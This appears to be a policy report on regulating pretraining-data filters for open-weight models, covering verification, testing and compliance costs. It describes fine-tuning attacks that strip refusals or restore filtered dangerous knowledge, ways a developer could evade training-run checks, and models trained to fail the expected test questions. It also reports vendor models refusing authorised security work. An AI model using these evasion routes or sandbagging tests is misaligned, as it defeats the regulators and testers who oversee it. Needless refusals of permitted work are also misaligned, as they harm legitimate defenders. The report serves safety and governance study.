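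The paper had already reported both weaknesses, but O'Brien came to think they matter more than he had believed. In 2025 he was somewhat reassured that anyone with a search tool could read the relevant papers without a model, so a model that merely repeated them would add little. That made sense when people mostly used models to answer questions. By late 2026, AI agents were running his experiments around the clock and helping him enormously, even though he was an experienced programmer. A model that can do work like this adds a great deal, even for someone who already has the documents.

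He now thinks a robust safeguard would have to stop a model both from learning a dangerous subject and from reasoning about it when the material is in the prompt. Nobody knows how to do this durably, and he thinks it will take new science, not just more of the existing methods. He thinks aggressive filtering may work for a time but doesn't expect it to keep working as models improve. He still values open-weight models, partly because outside safety researchers need them, and urges their developers to invest in better defences immediately.

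Filtering takes little computation and may still be worthwhile even if it doesn't stop skilled attackers. Many others give up early, lack money or don't know what to look for, and each extra step will stop some of them. If an unfiltered model no longer refuses, they can simply ask it for help. With a filtered model, they must also recognise and supply the right papers, or find somebody who has already restored the model's missing knowledge. Even if they supply the papers, they may not notice when the model misreads one because it lacks background knowledge.

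The strength of this reply depends on who the attackers are and how much of the work agents can do for them. It is persuasive when the attacker is an impulsive amateur interested in biology, who must also learn laboratory work that no document fully teaches. It is weaker when the attacker is patient and has a capable agent, because the agent can do the searching and sorting that used to discourage people. It hardly applies to hacking, since a model that solves 81% of exploit tasks needs little extra material.

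O'Brien and the defenders of partial barriers could agree that developers should filter and still disagree about how the law should treat those that do. If a law merely requires filtering, it adds an inexpensive obstacle. If it also treats a filtered model as safe to publish, or shields its developer from liability just because the model was filtered, it relies on the belief O'Brien warns against. A safe harbour could avoid this by expiring after a year or two unless the developer showed that its safeguards still worked against current attacks, including those that supply the text that was filtered out.

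## How a regulator could check compliance

Someone has to judge the evidence of compliance under process rules, outcome rules, or a safe harbour that expires unless the developer shows its safeguards still work. That evidence could be records of how the developer treated the training data, or tests of what the finished model can do after someone has tried to restore the missing knowledge. Records are easy to submit but hard to verify. Tests need more skill and equipment, but they measure something closer to what the law is meant to control.

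### Checking the filter

Under the sample process rule, a developer would submit the filter's code, its word list or classifier, its threshold, samples of the documents it removed and kept, and the training logs. An inspector could run the filter on fresh web pages to see whether it works as described, and biologists could read the samples to estimate how often the filter makes mistakes.

Needless removals are easy to find this way, but dangerous documents that the filter missed are much harder because they are rare. If inspectors read 30,000 randomly chosen documents that the filter kept and find none dangerous, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 10,000 of the kept documents are dangerous. A collection of 410 million documents, the size of the one O'Brien and colleagues filtered, could still contain up to about 41,000 dangerous ones. Inspectors would learn more by reading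 documents that the filter came close to removing, or by feeding it known dangerous documents and counting how many got through. The known dangerous documents should be real, because Chen and colleagues suspect that testing on artificial ones misled them about their own filter.

A developer could also pass all these checks by showing the inspector a filtered dataset and training the model on an unfiltered one. The inspector therefore has to verify that the records describe the training run that produced the published weights.

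### Why the finished weights don't settle it

An inspector can't reconstruct the training data from the weights. The weights are the sum of hundreds of thousands of small adjustments, each computed over millions of tokens, and no known procedure turns that sum back into documents. The weights are also far too small to hold all the text. At two bytes per weight, the larger Olmo 3 model takes up 64 gigabytes, while its pretraining text, at about four characters per token, would fill about 22 terabytes.

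Researchers can sometimes use a membership inference test to guess whether a model was trained on a particular document. If the model predicts the document unusually well, it may have been trained on it, or the document may simply be easy to predict. To tell which, in the strongest tests researchers train many reference models, some with the document and some without, and compare their predictions with those of the model under investigation.

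Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 reference models to test how well this works. They measured how often the test ranks a random training document above a random document from outside the training data, so guessing scores 50%. For models trained on a single pass through their data, as is common in large runs, the best score was just under 70%. The largest model, with about a billion parameters, scored 55%. Each test used 128 reference models, and no regulator could train that many models on the scale of Kimi K3.

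Tests of whole collections work better than tests of single documents. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) reports that adding up weak signals from many sentences can reliably indicate whether a dataset was part of the training data. That would suit a regulator, who cares more about whether a model was trained on virology as a whole than on any one paper. But Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that ordinary membership tests can't serve as proof, because nobody knows how often they would wrongly flag a model that wasn't trained on the documents. Measuring that would require retraining the same model without them.

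A process rule makes the problem even harder because the regulator needs evidence that documents were absent from the training data, and a weak test that detects nothing is poor evidence of that. Even a perfect test for specific documents could miss reworded versions of them. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a reworded text may carry the same sensitive information without matching the original.

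Zhang and colleagues consider some methods sound, including one that uses planted text. A regulator could adapt it by publishing harmless web pages that any compliant filter ought to remove, each containing a random string of characters. If the model later assigned higher probability to those strings than to others the regulator had generated the same way but never published, the developer had almost certainly trained on the pages. Finding no such difference would be much weaker evidence of compliance, because the developer's web crawler might never have visited the pages.

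### Proving what went into a training run

Better evidence has to come from the training run itself. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the term "proof of training data" for any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier which data produced a set of weights. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a version in which the developer saves the weights at intervals and records the exact order of the data. The verifier picks a few intervals, reruns the training from the weights saved at the start of each, and checks that the result matches the next saved weights.

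*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) identifies a loophole in which the developer could train on hidden data first and present the resulting model as its starting point. Rerunning every training interval would be thorough, but it would mean repeating the whole training run.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) greatly reduces the overhead of keeping such records. Its software stores a short fingerprint of the weights and data at every step, and replays a small random share of the steps to check them. The verifier also receives the initial weights, so a developer can't easily disguise a trained model as an untrained one. In tests on models with up to 2 billion parameters, the system lengthened training by at most 19%. A regulator with its own list of dangerous papers could check that none of them was used, even if the developer kept its data private, although an exact search would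 miss reworded copies.

Spot checks are weakest against short violations. If training departs from the record in $k$ steps, and the software replays each step with probability $p$, the chance that every violation escapes is $(1-p)^k$. Liu and Sharma replayed 1% of steps and almost always caught tampering large enough to matter, but they had spread it evenly through the run. The 305 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their models would fit into 38 of Olmo 3's pretraining steps. A developer that hid them there would escape replay with probability

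$$(1 - 0.01)^{38} \approx 0.68.$$

Replaying 8% of the steps would cut that to about 4%, but would take more computation. The system also works only if the developer can't tamper with the recording software, which runs on the developer's own machines.

In principle, cryptography could remove the need for trust. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it, such as the training data. But *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes training as substantially harder to prove than a single output. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, cite a system that needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step of a small image model. At that rate, proving Olmo 3's nearly 700,000 steps would take about 20 years, even if each step were as small as the image model's. Casper and colleagues expect proof of training to be useful for safety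 only in niche applications, even if it becomes practical.

For now, a regulator enforcing a process rule for large models would rely mostly on records that a determined developer could falsify. Enforcement would therefore depend heavily on penalties for lying and on employees willing to report it. That may be enough to deal with carelessness, which is probably more common than deliberate falsification.

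### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

A regulator can check compliance with an outcome rule without knowing what went into the training data. The developer submits the weights, and a tester tries to make the model as dangerous as a real attacker could. OpenAI ran a similar test on gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. In that test, Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch.

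The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with requests it had learned to refuse, which brought refusals close to zero. They then trained one version to solve biology problems with a web browser and another to solve hacking challenges. They compared these versions with three open-weight models and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" level of danger.

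The retrained model scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and below it on the rest. In outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats, the two did about equally well. The retrained model was generally the most capable of the open models in biology, though usually by a small margin. The hacking training barely improved its results. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach the High level in either subject.

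Wallace and colleagues made a serious attempt to find the worst case, but they did not measure how durable the filter was, because they never trained the model on the documents it had removed. They acknowledge that doing so might have raised the model's scores. An outcome rule meant to test filtering should require this training.

METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the methods before the release and made 17 recommendations, nine of which OpenAI adopted. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six most urgent ones. In the sixth, METR had asked for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance but did not share them.

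o3 had already beaten the expert standard on three of four biology tests, so METR thought the fourth was especially important to the verdict. That test, ProtocolQA, measures how well a model finds errors in laboratory procedures. An earlier version gave scores that were too high, and OpenAI corrected it and retested the models. If a law had relied on the earlier version, a company's permission to publish its model could have depended on a faulty test.

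### A sample standard

A legal standard would have to state the subject, the tester's budget and the permitted score. For example:

> *The subject is the engineering of viruses that infect people. Before release, an accredited laboratory may spend $20,000 on computing and $80,000 on data and staff to restore the model's knowledge, and may use every document that the developer's filter removed. The model passes if it never answers more than 35% of the questions correctly on a confidential fill-in test, where guessing earns 25%.*

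The testing budget determines which attackers the rule is meant to stop. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and groups with resources comparable to the original developer's. A budget of $100,000 covers the skilled developers and perhaps a small professional team. OpenAI's hypothetical attacker had much more money. A tester with that much money and the removed documents to train on could probably make any capable model fail.

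A model could meet a fixed score limit without any filtering, because the score measures only how much the model knows. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored 36.3%, so it would have passed under a limit of 40%. That is defensible, since a model that knows so little is of limited help to anyone. Measuring the safeguard itself would require comparing the filtered model with an otherwise identical unfiltered model, and somebody would have to pay to train the second one.

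The same model can also pass or fail depending on which measure the regulator chooses. The table shows whether the model that O'Brien and colleagues trained with their strong filter would meet each of five possible requirements.

| Requirement | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| At most 35% on the fill-in test, before any attack | 24.4% | Pass |
| At most 35% on the multiple-choice test, before any attack | 35.4% | Fail |
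| Still worse than the unfiltered model after 5,000 steps of fine-tuning | Still worse after 10,000 | Pass |
| Still worse after $1,000 of computing | The attack stopped at about $50 | Unknown |
| Unable to answer with the relevant abstract in the prompt | Answered well | Fail |

Casper and colleagues list tokens, steps, computation and effort as competing ways to measure an attack. Steps are the worst choice for a law because they have no fixed size. O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning steps averaged about 30,000 tokens, while Olmo 3's pretraining steps contained 8 million, so "5,000 steps" could mean 150 million tokens or 40 billion. Money is closer to what limits an attacker, although the same dollar budget buys more computation as computing gets cheaper. The sample standard therefore sets a budget and lets the tester choose the method.

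### What a pass would mean

A proxy test measures a model's answers but not the practical work that building a weapon takes. Proxy tests can also give different results from one another. After OpenAI's retraining, gpt-oss beat the expert standard on long written questions about biological threats but fell short of it at finding errors in laboratory procedures. A regulator who used only the written questions would have thought the model more dangerous than one who used only the laboratory procedures.

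Some newer tests come closer to laboratory work. For one OpenAI test, scientists wrote down procedures they had used themselves but that weren't available online, then introduced mistakes for the model to diagnose. This tests practical experience better than factual questions do, but it can't show whether a beginner with the model's help would succeed in the lab. The 35% limit in the sample standard is a judgement about how much knowledge is too much, and a legislature should present it as one.

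Developers want a low score on these tests, so they could also train a model to fail the expected questions while leaving the rest of its knowledge intact. The public version of the biology proxy test is especially vulnerable to this. OpenAI used the test's questions as training material when it simulated an attacker.

Keeping the test questions confidential helps, and so does choosing them only after the developer has committed to a set of weights, as the auditor does in Liang and colleagues' system. They use cryptography because they assume that the weights will stay private. A regulator of open-weight models could use a simpler method, in which the developer deposits a digital fingerprint of the model file before the test. After publication, anyone could confirm that the released file matched the fingerprint.

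No test can anticipate later improvements in fine-tuning. Attackers can also train for longer. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that in all 72 runs of extended attacks on models with safeguards added in post-training, the final model was more harmful than the starting one. A tester should therefore report scores at several budgets, such as $1,000, $10,000 and $100,000, as well as a verdict. If the score is still climbing at the budget limit, a slightly better attack would probably break through.

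### Keeping the evidence secret

Inspections of either kind involve hazardous material. An attacker could use even a small sample of the removed documents as a reading list. A word list is less sensitive, since many of its terms appear in textbooks. The classifier may be worse, because an attacker could use it to find dangerous documents.

Filters could still be worth publishing, because outside scientists might notice errors such as the HIV drug on O'Brien and colleagues' word list, and a filter that nobody can examine might remove far more than it should. A sensible compromise would be to publish the subjects covered, the share of documents removed and the measured error rates, but show the documents and the classifier only to inspectors. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* suggests a similar arrangement, in which outside verifiers who are legally bound to secrecy check training data. Wallace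 and colleagues took a similar approach with their attack, describing it only in general terms and keeping the retrained weights private.

The testing laboratory has even more to guard, because by the end of its work it holds the removed documents, a working method of attack and the most dangerous version of the model it could make. It needs vetted staff and computers that outsiders can't reach. The weights themselves are also valuable enough to attract thieves before release.

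### What each rule lets an inspector establish

Under a process rule, an inspector can confirm that a filter works on samples and that the developer's records are consistent. Even perfect records wouldn't show that harmful capabilities are hard to restore in the finished model. Under an outcome rule, the inspector can measure that difficulty directly, for a particular attack and budget, without knowing how the developer achieved it.

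Under a disclosure rule, an inspector can confirm that the developer has completed every item on the form. How hard it is to check whether the answers are true depends on the item. Claims about training data are as hard to check as any other records. Claims about tampering tests are easier to check, because once the weights are public, any competent laboratory can attack the same model and compare results. This is an advantage of open weights, though outsiders would have to find their own training data for these attacks.

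Voluntary disclosure has so far given regulators little to check. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation for ten of the most-downloaded open-weight language model families of 2025 and found that six mentioned choosing training data for safety. Some did so in only a sentence or two, and some of the passages were about training after pretraining. Under the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, developers describe their filtering methods in their documentation. Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026), in *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering*, object that this relies entirely on trust, with checks only after somebody reports or detects a violation. They were writing about copyright, but a description of a filter for biology data would be no easier to confirm.

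Even honest reports may be hard to use. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that developers' biological evaluations differ so much in methods, baselines and format that regulators struggle to compare them. A useful disclosure form would collect the same figures from every developer, including the attack budget and the scores before and after the attack.

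A developer can use any of this evidence to claim a safe harbour, but it has to show that it filtered, which gives it a reason to keep good records from the start. Under a process rule, the regulator would generally have to show that the developer didn't filter before it could punish a breach.

### Who could inspect

Government institutes are the obvious candidates to run the most sensitive tests. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot released the weights, and AISI researchers have worked on filtering. That experience is relevant, though testing a model's abilities is a smaller job than trying to restore knowledge removed from it.

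The EU AI Office, which oversees the largest models under the EU's AI Act, has hired a consortium to monitor how AI might spread access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats (SecureBio, 2026). FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, leads the consortium, and SecureBio will develop the biological tests. SecureBio had an earlier contract with CAISI and also helped OpenAI test gpt-oss. So few organisations have this expertise that the same one may work for both a regulator and the companies it regulates. An accreditation scheme would therefore need rules on conflicts of interest.

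Without legal powers, a private auditor has to accept the developer's terms, as METR did with OpenAI. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI limited METR's recommendations to changes that could be made within 14 working days. OpenAI also reviewed METR's public account before publication and had METR remove a reference to an earlier draft, although METR says its conclusions did not change. An accredited auditor would need the right to set the scope of its own tests, see the thresholds and publish its verdict.

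A British or European inspector has no power to demand training logs from developers in China. Testing a model requires only its weights, but testing it before release requires the developer's cooperation. There are some signs that such cooperation is possible. Z.AI's framework with Concordia AI calls worst-case tests under hostile fine-tuning necessary before releasing weights, and says auditors need full access to the model. It also reports that selected security partners evaluated GLM-5.3 before its weights became public. An accredited tester could use that interval to test the model, if the developer agreed.

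## What a requirement would cost, and its effect on smaller developers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists high cost as one obstacle to filtering large datasets. In the best-documented case, running the filter was cheap. Expert labels and tests cost more. The largest risk is having to train the same model twice.

### Running the filter

O'Brien and colleagues calculated the computation for building and running their most expensive filter, as a share of the computation for training one model:

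$$\frac{2.62 \times 10^{20}\ \text{FLOPs}}{3.14 \times 10^{22}\ \text{FLOPs}} \approx 0.83\%.$$

Their training figure is higher than the six-FLOP rule gives, mainly because their software repeated some calculations to save memory. About 70% of the filter's share of the compute went to building it, mostly to having language models label documents and write artificial examples. A developer that reused the finished classifier would avoid that compute.

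Chips rent by the hour, however, and the filtering run occupied 80 H100 chips for about a day and a half:

$$80 \times 36 = 2{,}880\ \text{chip-hours}.$$

EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives a price of $2.95 per H100-hour in late November, which puts the cost of the run at about $8,500. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists a similar price of $2.82. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a median advertised price of $3.53 in mid-October, which would raise the cost to only about $10,200.

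Measured in chip time, filtering added much more than 0.83%. At the chip speed assumed earlier, training one of the team's models would take about 26,000 chip-hours, so the filtering run added roughly 11%. The classifier is tiny and the word search runs on ordinary processors, so the expensive chips probably did very little for much of that time. A better-organised run might use less chip time.

The share also falls as models grow, because the cost of filtering depends on the amount of text, while the cost of training also depends on the size of the model. Olmo 3 32B trained on about ten times as much text as these models. At the same rate, filtering that text would take 28,800 chip-hours and cost $85,000, about 2.5% of the cost of training the base model.

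### Labels, tests and paperwork

O'Brien and colleagues didn't have to pay for expert labels because they started with papers from the WMDP project, including 24,453 that specialists had marked as relevant to the biology proxy test and 66,360 on general biology. The $200,000 that project spent also covered tests and other subjects, so labels for one subject might cost less. But a filter aimed at truly dangerous material would need experts who are harder to find.

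The team also filtered only English text. Casper and colleagues list the web's many languages among the main difficulties of filtering at scale. A laboratory that trains on Chinese, Arabic and English would need a way to find dangerous documents in all three languages and people who can check the results.

Labels may get cheaper. Rathi and Radford found that a classifier trained on rough labels could become more accurate than the labels themselves if it classified individual tokens, but not if it classified whole documents. However, they studied medicine, where mistakes are easy to spot and reading the examples doesn't require a security clearance.

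Testing is another expense. The sample standard for an outcome rule allowed an accredited laboratory to spend $100,000 attacking a model, more than ten times the cost of running the filter on the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Developers may have to pay for testing more than once. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends retesting the affected parts whenever a developer makes a material change to the training data, post-training, design, tools or method of release.

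The cost of paperwork is the hardest to estimate because good figures for small AI developers don't seem to exist. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (Mishcon de Reya, 2026) argues that a large company can absorb compliance costs more easily than a small open-source team, but gives no amounts. An organised team should need days rather than months to comply with a disclosure rule that covers only what it removed and how. If the rule also requires the results of a serious attack, the developer has to pay for that as well.

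The table sets these costs beside the cost of training, at $2.95 per chip-hour. The figures for labels and testing are rough.

| Cost | 6.9 billion parameters, 550 billion tokens | 32 billion parameters, 5.5 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Training the base model | $77,000 | $3.4 million |
| Running the filter | $8,500 | $85,000 |
| Expert labels for a new subject | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| One attack test | $100,000 | $100,000 |

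Labels and testing together cost $300,000 regardless of model size. That is about four times the cost of training the smaller model and about 9% of the cost of training the larger one.

### Mistakes that appear after training

A developer that finds a fault in post-training can return to the base model and try again. Repeating all of Olmo 3 32B's post-training would take about nine days and cost about $650,000 at the same chip price, and a narrow repair would be much faster and cheaper. A mistake in the filter, however, affects the base model. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer may not discover the mistake until the end of a long run and may then have to retrain from scratch. For Olmo 3 32B, retraining would take another 47 days and cost another $3.4 million, and the developer would then have to repeat post-training.

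If one model in ten failed its test and had to be retrained from the start, the average cost would be $340,000 per model, four times the cost of running the filter. The failure rate is unknown because no regulator has yet applied such a test.

Removing too much training data is cheaper to correct than removing too little. A developer that removes too much can train the finished model on the missing harmless documents, and the experiments on restoring filtered models suggest that this costs little. If it removes too little, it can only try unlearning, which attackers can reverse, or repeat the pretraining. Under an outcome rule, a cautious developer would therefore filter heavily, making the model less useful to biologists and doctors. A loosely worded process rule would instead encourage light filtering.

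Developers can reduce the risk with a pilot. Training two models of 6.9 billion parameters, one with the filter and one without, would cost about $154,000, less than 5% of the cost of the larger run. They can also give the proxy test to intermediate versions of the large model and stop training early if the scores rise. Neither check is fully reliable. The pilot may understate the problem because a larger model may learn more from the few documents a filter misses. In the large model, the scores may not rise until mid-training, which often contains a lot of science and comes near the end of the run.

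If a model fails the test for publication, a company that sells access to its models can still recover some of the money it spent by hosting the model and keeping the weights private. A non-profit group that trains models to publish them would lose most of what it had paid for.

### What legitimate users would lose

The best measurements of lost knowledge come from biology. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models without viral proteins. In the largest one, the agreement between predicted and measured effects of mutations in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, fell by 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement. The model also became 2.8 percentage points less accurate at predicting which distant parts of a viral protein touch when it folds. For non-viral proteins, the same predictions improved slightly.

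Most of the loss in the models' performance on viral proteins involved viruses that infect people but are not on the team's list of especially dangerous pathogens. The filter would therefore set HIV researchers back a great deal while adding little security. They could restore the model by fine-tuning it for less than $80, if someone in the laboratory knew how. A skilled attacker could do the same, so a filter that virologists can undo this cheaply is a weak barrier to such an attacker.

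Evidence about how filtering would affect doctors is less direct. Rathi and Radford deliberately removed medical content from training data, and an AI judge rated the models with token filtering about ten times less correct on common health questions than an unfiltered model. No legislature is likely to require such a filter, but the result shows what would happen if a filter for biological weapons also removed ordinary medical content. O'Brien and colleagues' word list already includes "immunosuppressive therapies", "microcephaly" and "herpes simplex virus type 1", but they did not test their models on clinical work.

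The evidence on security defenders comes from the refusals Hugging Face met while dealing with a break-in and from practitioners' experience. Mishcon de Reya reports that vendors' models regularly refuse to help with authorised attack exercises or analyse live hacking tools, even when there is a contract and written permission. It says running open weights locally is currently the only reliable way to do this work. The firm gives no count of refusals, but its complaint is consistent with what happened at Hugging Face.

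These cases concern refusals, but filtering could be worse for defenders. A security team can strip the refusals from an open-weight model in an afternoon but would have to teach a filtered model the subject it was never taught. However, Kimi K3.1 Pro improved greatly at finding and fixing flaws even after Moonshot removed security data. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can separate attack from defence at all.

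A hosted, unfiltered model for vetted specialists would suit many vaccine researchers, but not people whose classified or legally privileged material must stay on their own machines. Mishcon de Reya gives the need to keep such material in-house as a main reason for using open weights. Checking who qualifies also takes staff, and a small laboratory may have no hosted service.

### Developers who pretrain and developers who don't

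Frontier laboratories could pay for labels and tests without noticing. Several already filter their data.

Mid-sized laboratories also pretrain, but some can afford only one full run. For a laboratory that can pay for only one model like Olmo 3 32B, the filter, labels and test would add about 11% to the cost. It could budget for that, but not for a second run if a failed test required one.

Academic and non-profit groups train smaller models, often with help. The cloud company CoreWeave donated the chips that O'Brien and colleagues used to develop their filters, and a single $476,000 contract covered all of the team's pretraining runs. Paying $300,000 for labels and a test would have used most of that. A process rule without a research exemption would also have stopped the team from publishing its unfiltered model, which other researchers need to measure what filtering does.

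Many other developers never pretrain anything. A hospital that fine-tunes Olmo 3 to write better discharge summaries cannot change the data the Allen Institute pretrained it on. The sample process rule would not affect the hospital, because it applies to developers before they pretrain. The sample outcome rule applies to anyone who publishes a model's weights, so the hospital would need a $100,000 test before publishing its version.

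The obvious remedy is to let the hospital rely on the test of the base model, provided the hospital's own training hasn't restored the knowledge that was filtered out. A vaccine company that fine-tunes a filtered model on virology papers and publishes the result may unintentionally undo the filtering. A sensible rule would require a new test from anyone who fine-tunes on the restricted subject and exempt those who fine-tune on unrelated ones.

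Developers who build on other people's models have little protection if the original developer's claims turn out to be false. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*, a law firm's guide for companies, notes that the origin of training data is not always clear and that companies running open-weight models themselves may have no indemnity from the provider. If the developer of a base model falsified its filtering records, a hospital that had fine-tuned the model could be left with an illegal model and nobody to sue. Even if the developer corrected the problem by releasing a new base model, the hospital would have to repeat its fine-tuning.

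### Three possible triggers

A legislature can limit a requirement to certain developers based on how much computation they used, how much money they make, or what their models can do. The thresholds in this table are illustrative.

| Developer | More than 10²⁴ FLOPs of its own training | Revenue above $100 million | Model scores above 35% on the fill-in biology test without a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
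| Large company with a frontier model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New company with a model like Olmo 3 32B | Yes | No | Probably |
| Non-profit group with a model like O'Brien and colleagues' | No | No | Yes, at 36.3% |
| Hospital chain that publishes a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B | No | Yes | Yes, at about 46% |

A major practical advantage of using computation is that developers can calculate it before training, while they can still filter the data. The threshold would exempt most academic groups. It would also exempt the largest protein model in Maiwald and colleagues' study, which used less than a hundredth of the threshold amount, even though designing viruses is a more direct danger than answering questions about them. Biological models would need their own threshold. The law would also have to make clear that a hospital's total excludes the computation used to train the base model.

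A developer's revenue shows whether it can pay for safety measures, but is a poor guide to how dangerous its model is. A new company with no customers can publish a very capable model and fall below a revenue threshold, while a hospital chain that published a model would have to comply because of money it earned from treating patients.

A threshold based on capability would track the danger most closely, but a developer can't measure a model's capability in time to filter its training data. Developers would have to predict the score from earlier models of similar size, or filter the data for every model as a precaution. They would also have to run the test to learn whether they were exempt, though a first screening costs far less than a full attack.

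The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends outside audits for open models that are more capable than the best closed models, standard tests for those that match them, and simplified tests for those well below them. This spares small developers the more demanding tests, but it sets no fixed limit on capability because the thresholds rise as closed models improve. The same is true of Moonshot's promise to stay behind the best closed models.

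### Whether the costs favour large companies

Critics' main argument against such rules is the cost of compliance. Anthropic has called for mandatory safety testing of sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Mishcon de Reya describes the charge against it, which is that large laboratories use safety and fear of China to justify costs that only they can afford, and that small open developers gradually disappear as a result. Anthropic sells closed models, so it would gain if that happened. It replies that the rules should depend on capability and exempt smaller developers. Mishcon de Reya agrees with that structure but doesn't want AI laboratories alone to set the thresholds.

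The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* points out that any company with servers can host an open-weight model, and that competition between hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing. If the critics are right that a requirement would lead to fewer open models, users could pay more, including those who never ask about biology.

The cost figures do not support the charge against the filter, since an extra $85,000 is unlikely to stop a developer who is already spending $3.4 million. The charge is much stronger against labels and tests, which cost a small developer the same $300,000 as a large one. A threshold of 10²⁴ FLOPs would remove most of this unfairness, because a developer above it is usually spending millions on training anyway.

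A public body could reduce developers' costs by paying for the labels and the classifier once and sharing them. Each developer would then pay only to run the filter. If the body also published a filtered dataset, small groups would not need to run the filter themselves.

Sharing a filtered dataset creates a security problem, however. If the original collection is already public, as the web dataset that O'Brien and colleagues used is, anyone can compare the two versions and list the missing documents. The team's experiments suggest that such a list would be of limited use to an attacker. Fine-tuning a filtered model on 80,000 of the removed documents, chosen because the classifier rated them most likely to be relevant, restored less knowledge than the same amount of text from the expert-labelled papers. The researchers expect the gap to shrink if an attacker has everything the filter removed.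 A public body could avoid the problem by collecting new text and never releasing the unfiltered version.

A mistake in a shared filter would affect every model trained with it. If the filter missed a dangerous set of papers, all those models could learn from them, and if it removed papers on an HIV drug, they would all be worse at helping HIV researchers. Several approved filters would be safer than one, but developers would have to pay for labels more than once.

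Governments could also pay for tests. Fifty tests a year at $100,000 each would cost $5 million. There is some precedent for running such tests on public computers, since O'Brien and colleagues ran their attacks on Isambard, a British research computer. The Manhattan Institute suggests protecting laboratories from antitrust law when they cooperate on security, if they regularly release open-weight models that have passed independent risk tests. But that would mostly help large laboratories that want to cooperate, and would do little for a small developer that needs money for a test.

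None of these remedies removes the risk of retraining. Mid-sized laboratories are most exposed to it, because they are large enough for the law to cover but may not survive paying for a second training run. A process rule is easier on them because they can finish complying before they rent the chips. A safe harbour could offer similar certainty if a regulator approved the data filter in advance, but if it also required an expensive test, only large companies could afford the protection, and small ones would remain open to lawsuits.

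Under advance approval, a laboratory could use an approved filter and still produce a dangerous model. The regulator would then have to either allow publication, putting the public at risk because of its own mistake, or block it. If it blocked publication, the laboratory would have to pay for retraining because of the regulator's mistake, unless the government covered part of the cost.

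## What current rules and proposals ask, and which models they reach

No government in Europe or the United States approves training-data filters in advance, and no law in force there requires developers to filter out dangerous scientific knowledge. China requires some developers to filter their training data, but for illegal content rather than virology. Most current law on AI models resembles a disclosure rule, and the closest thing to an outcome rule is a sentence in a voluntary European code.

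### The European Union

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires every developer that offers a general-purpose AI model in Europe to write technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the model's training data. The documentation must explain how the developer curated the data, including any filtering.

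Developers that publish a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to write that documentation. To qualify, they must let anyone use, modify and share the model, and publish its weights with information about its design and use. The Act therefore exempts many open-weight developers from the one duty through which a regulator would learn whether they filtered their training data. They must still publish the training-data summary. Its official template has a section on removing illegal content, but papers on engineering viruses are legal, so a developer can complete the form without mentioning biology.

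The exemption does not cover models with what the Act calls systemic risk, according to Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs, about nine times the compute used to train Olmo 3 32B. Article 55 requires developers to test these models, including by attacking them, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents and to protect the models from theft. It lets developers choose which safeguards to use.

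The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its safety chapter applies to the few companies whose models carry systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the chapter could influence what other countries expect of developers. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the text.

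Measure 5.1 of the chapter is the most relevant to open weights. It requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)", taking into account how the developer releases the model. Filtering the training data is the first of eight safeguards it lists as examples, so filtering is optional. The Code illustrates filtering with data that might teach a model bad tendencies, such as written reasoning that misrepresents how the model reached its answer. This is not the strongest use of filtering, which has worked much better on specialist facts than on tendencies.

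The robustness requirement could matter more than the list of examples. A developer that publishes weights protected only by refusal training would have trouble claiming that this safeguard is robust to fine-tuning, since a few dozen steps can remove the refusals. A developer that filtered its pretraining data would have a better case. Measure 5.1 requires an outcome, but the Code doesn't say how much fine-tuning a safeguard has to survive. The EU AI Office, which enforces this part of the Act, could set a threshold through guidance.

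Even without an amendment, the Code could also come to call for filtering. Its opening principles say that signatories will often need to adopt at least the state of the art, and they favour methods that reduce biological risks without unduly reducing a model's value to medicine. They also give credit for other methods that achieve equal or better results, so a developer could use localisation instead.

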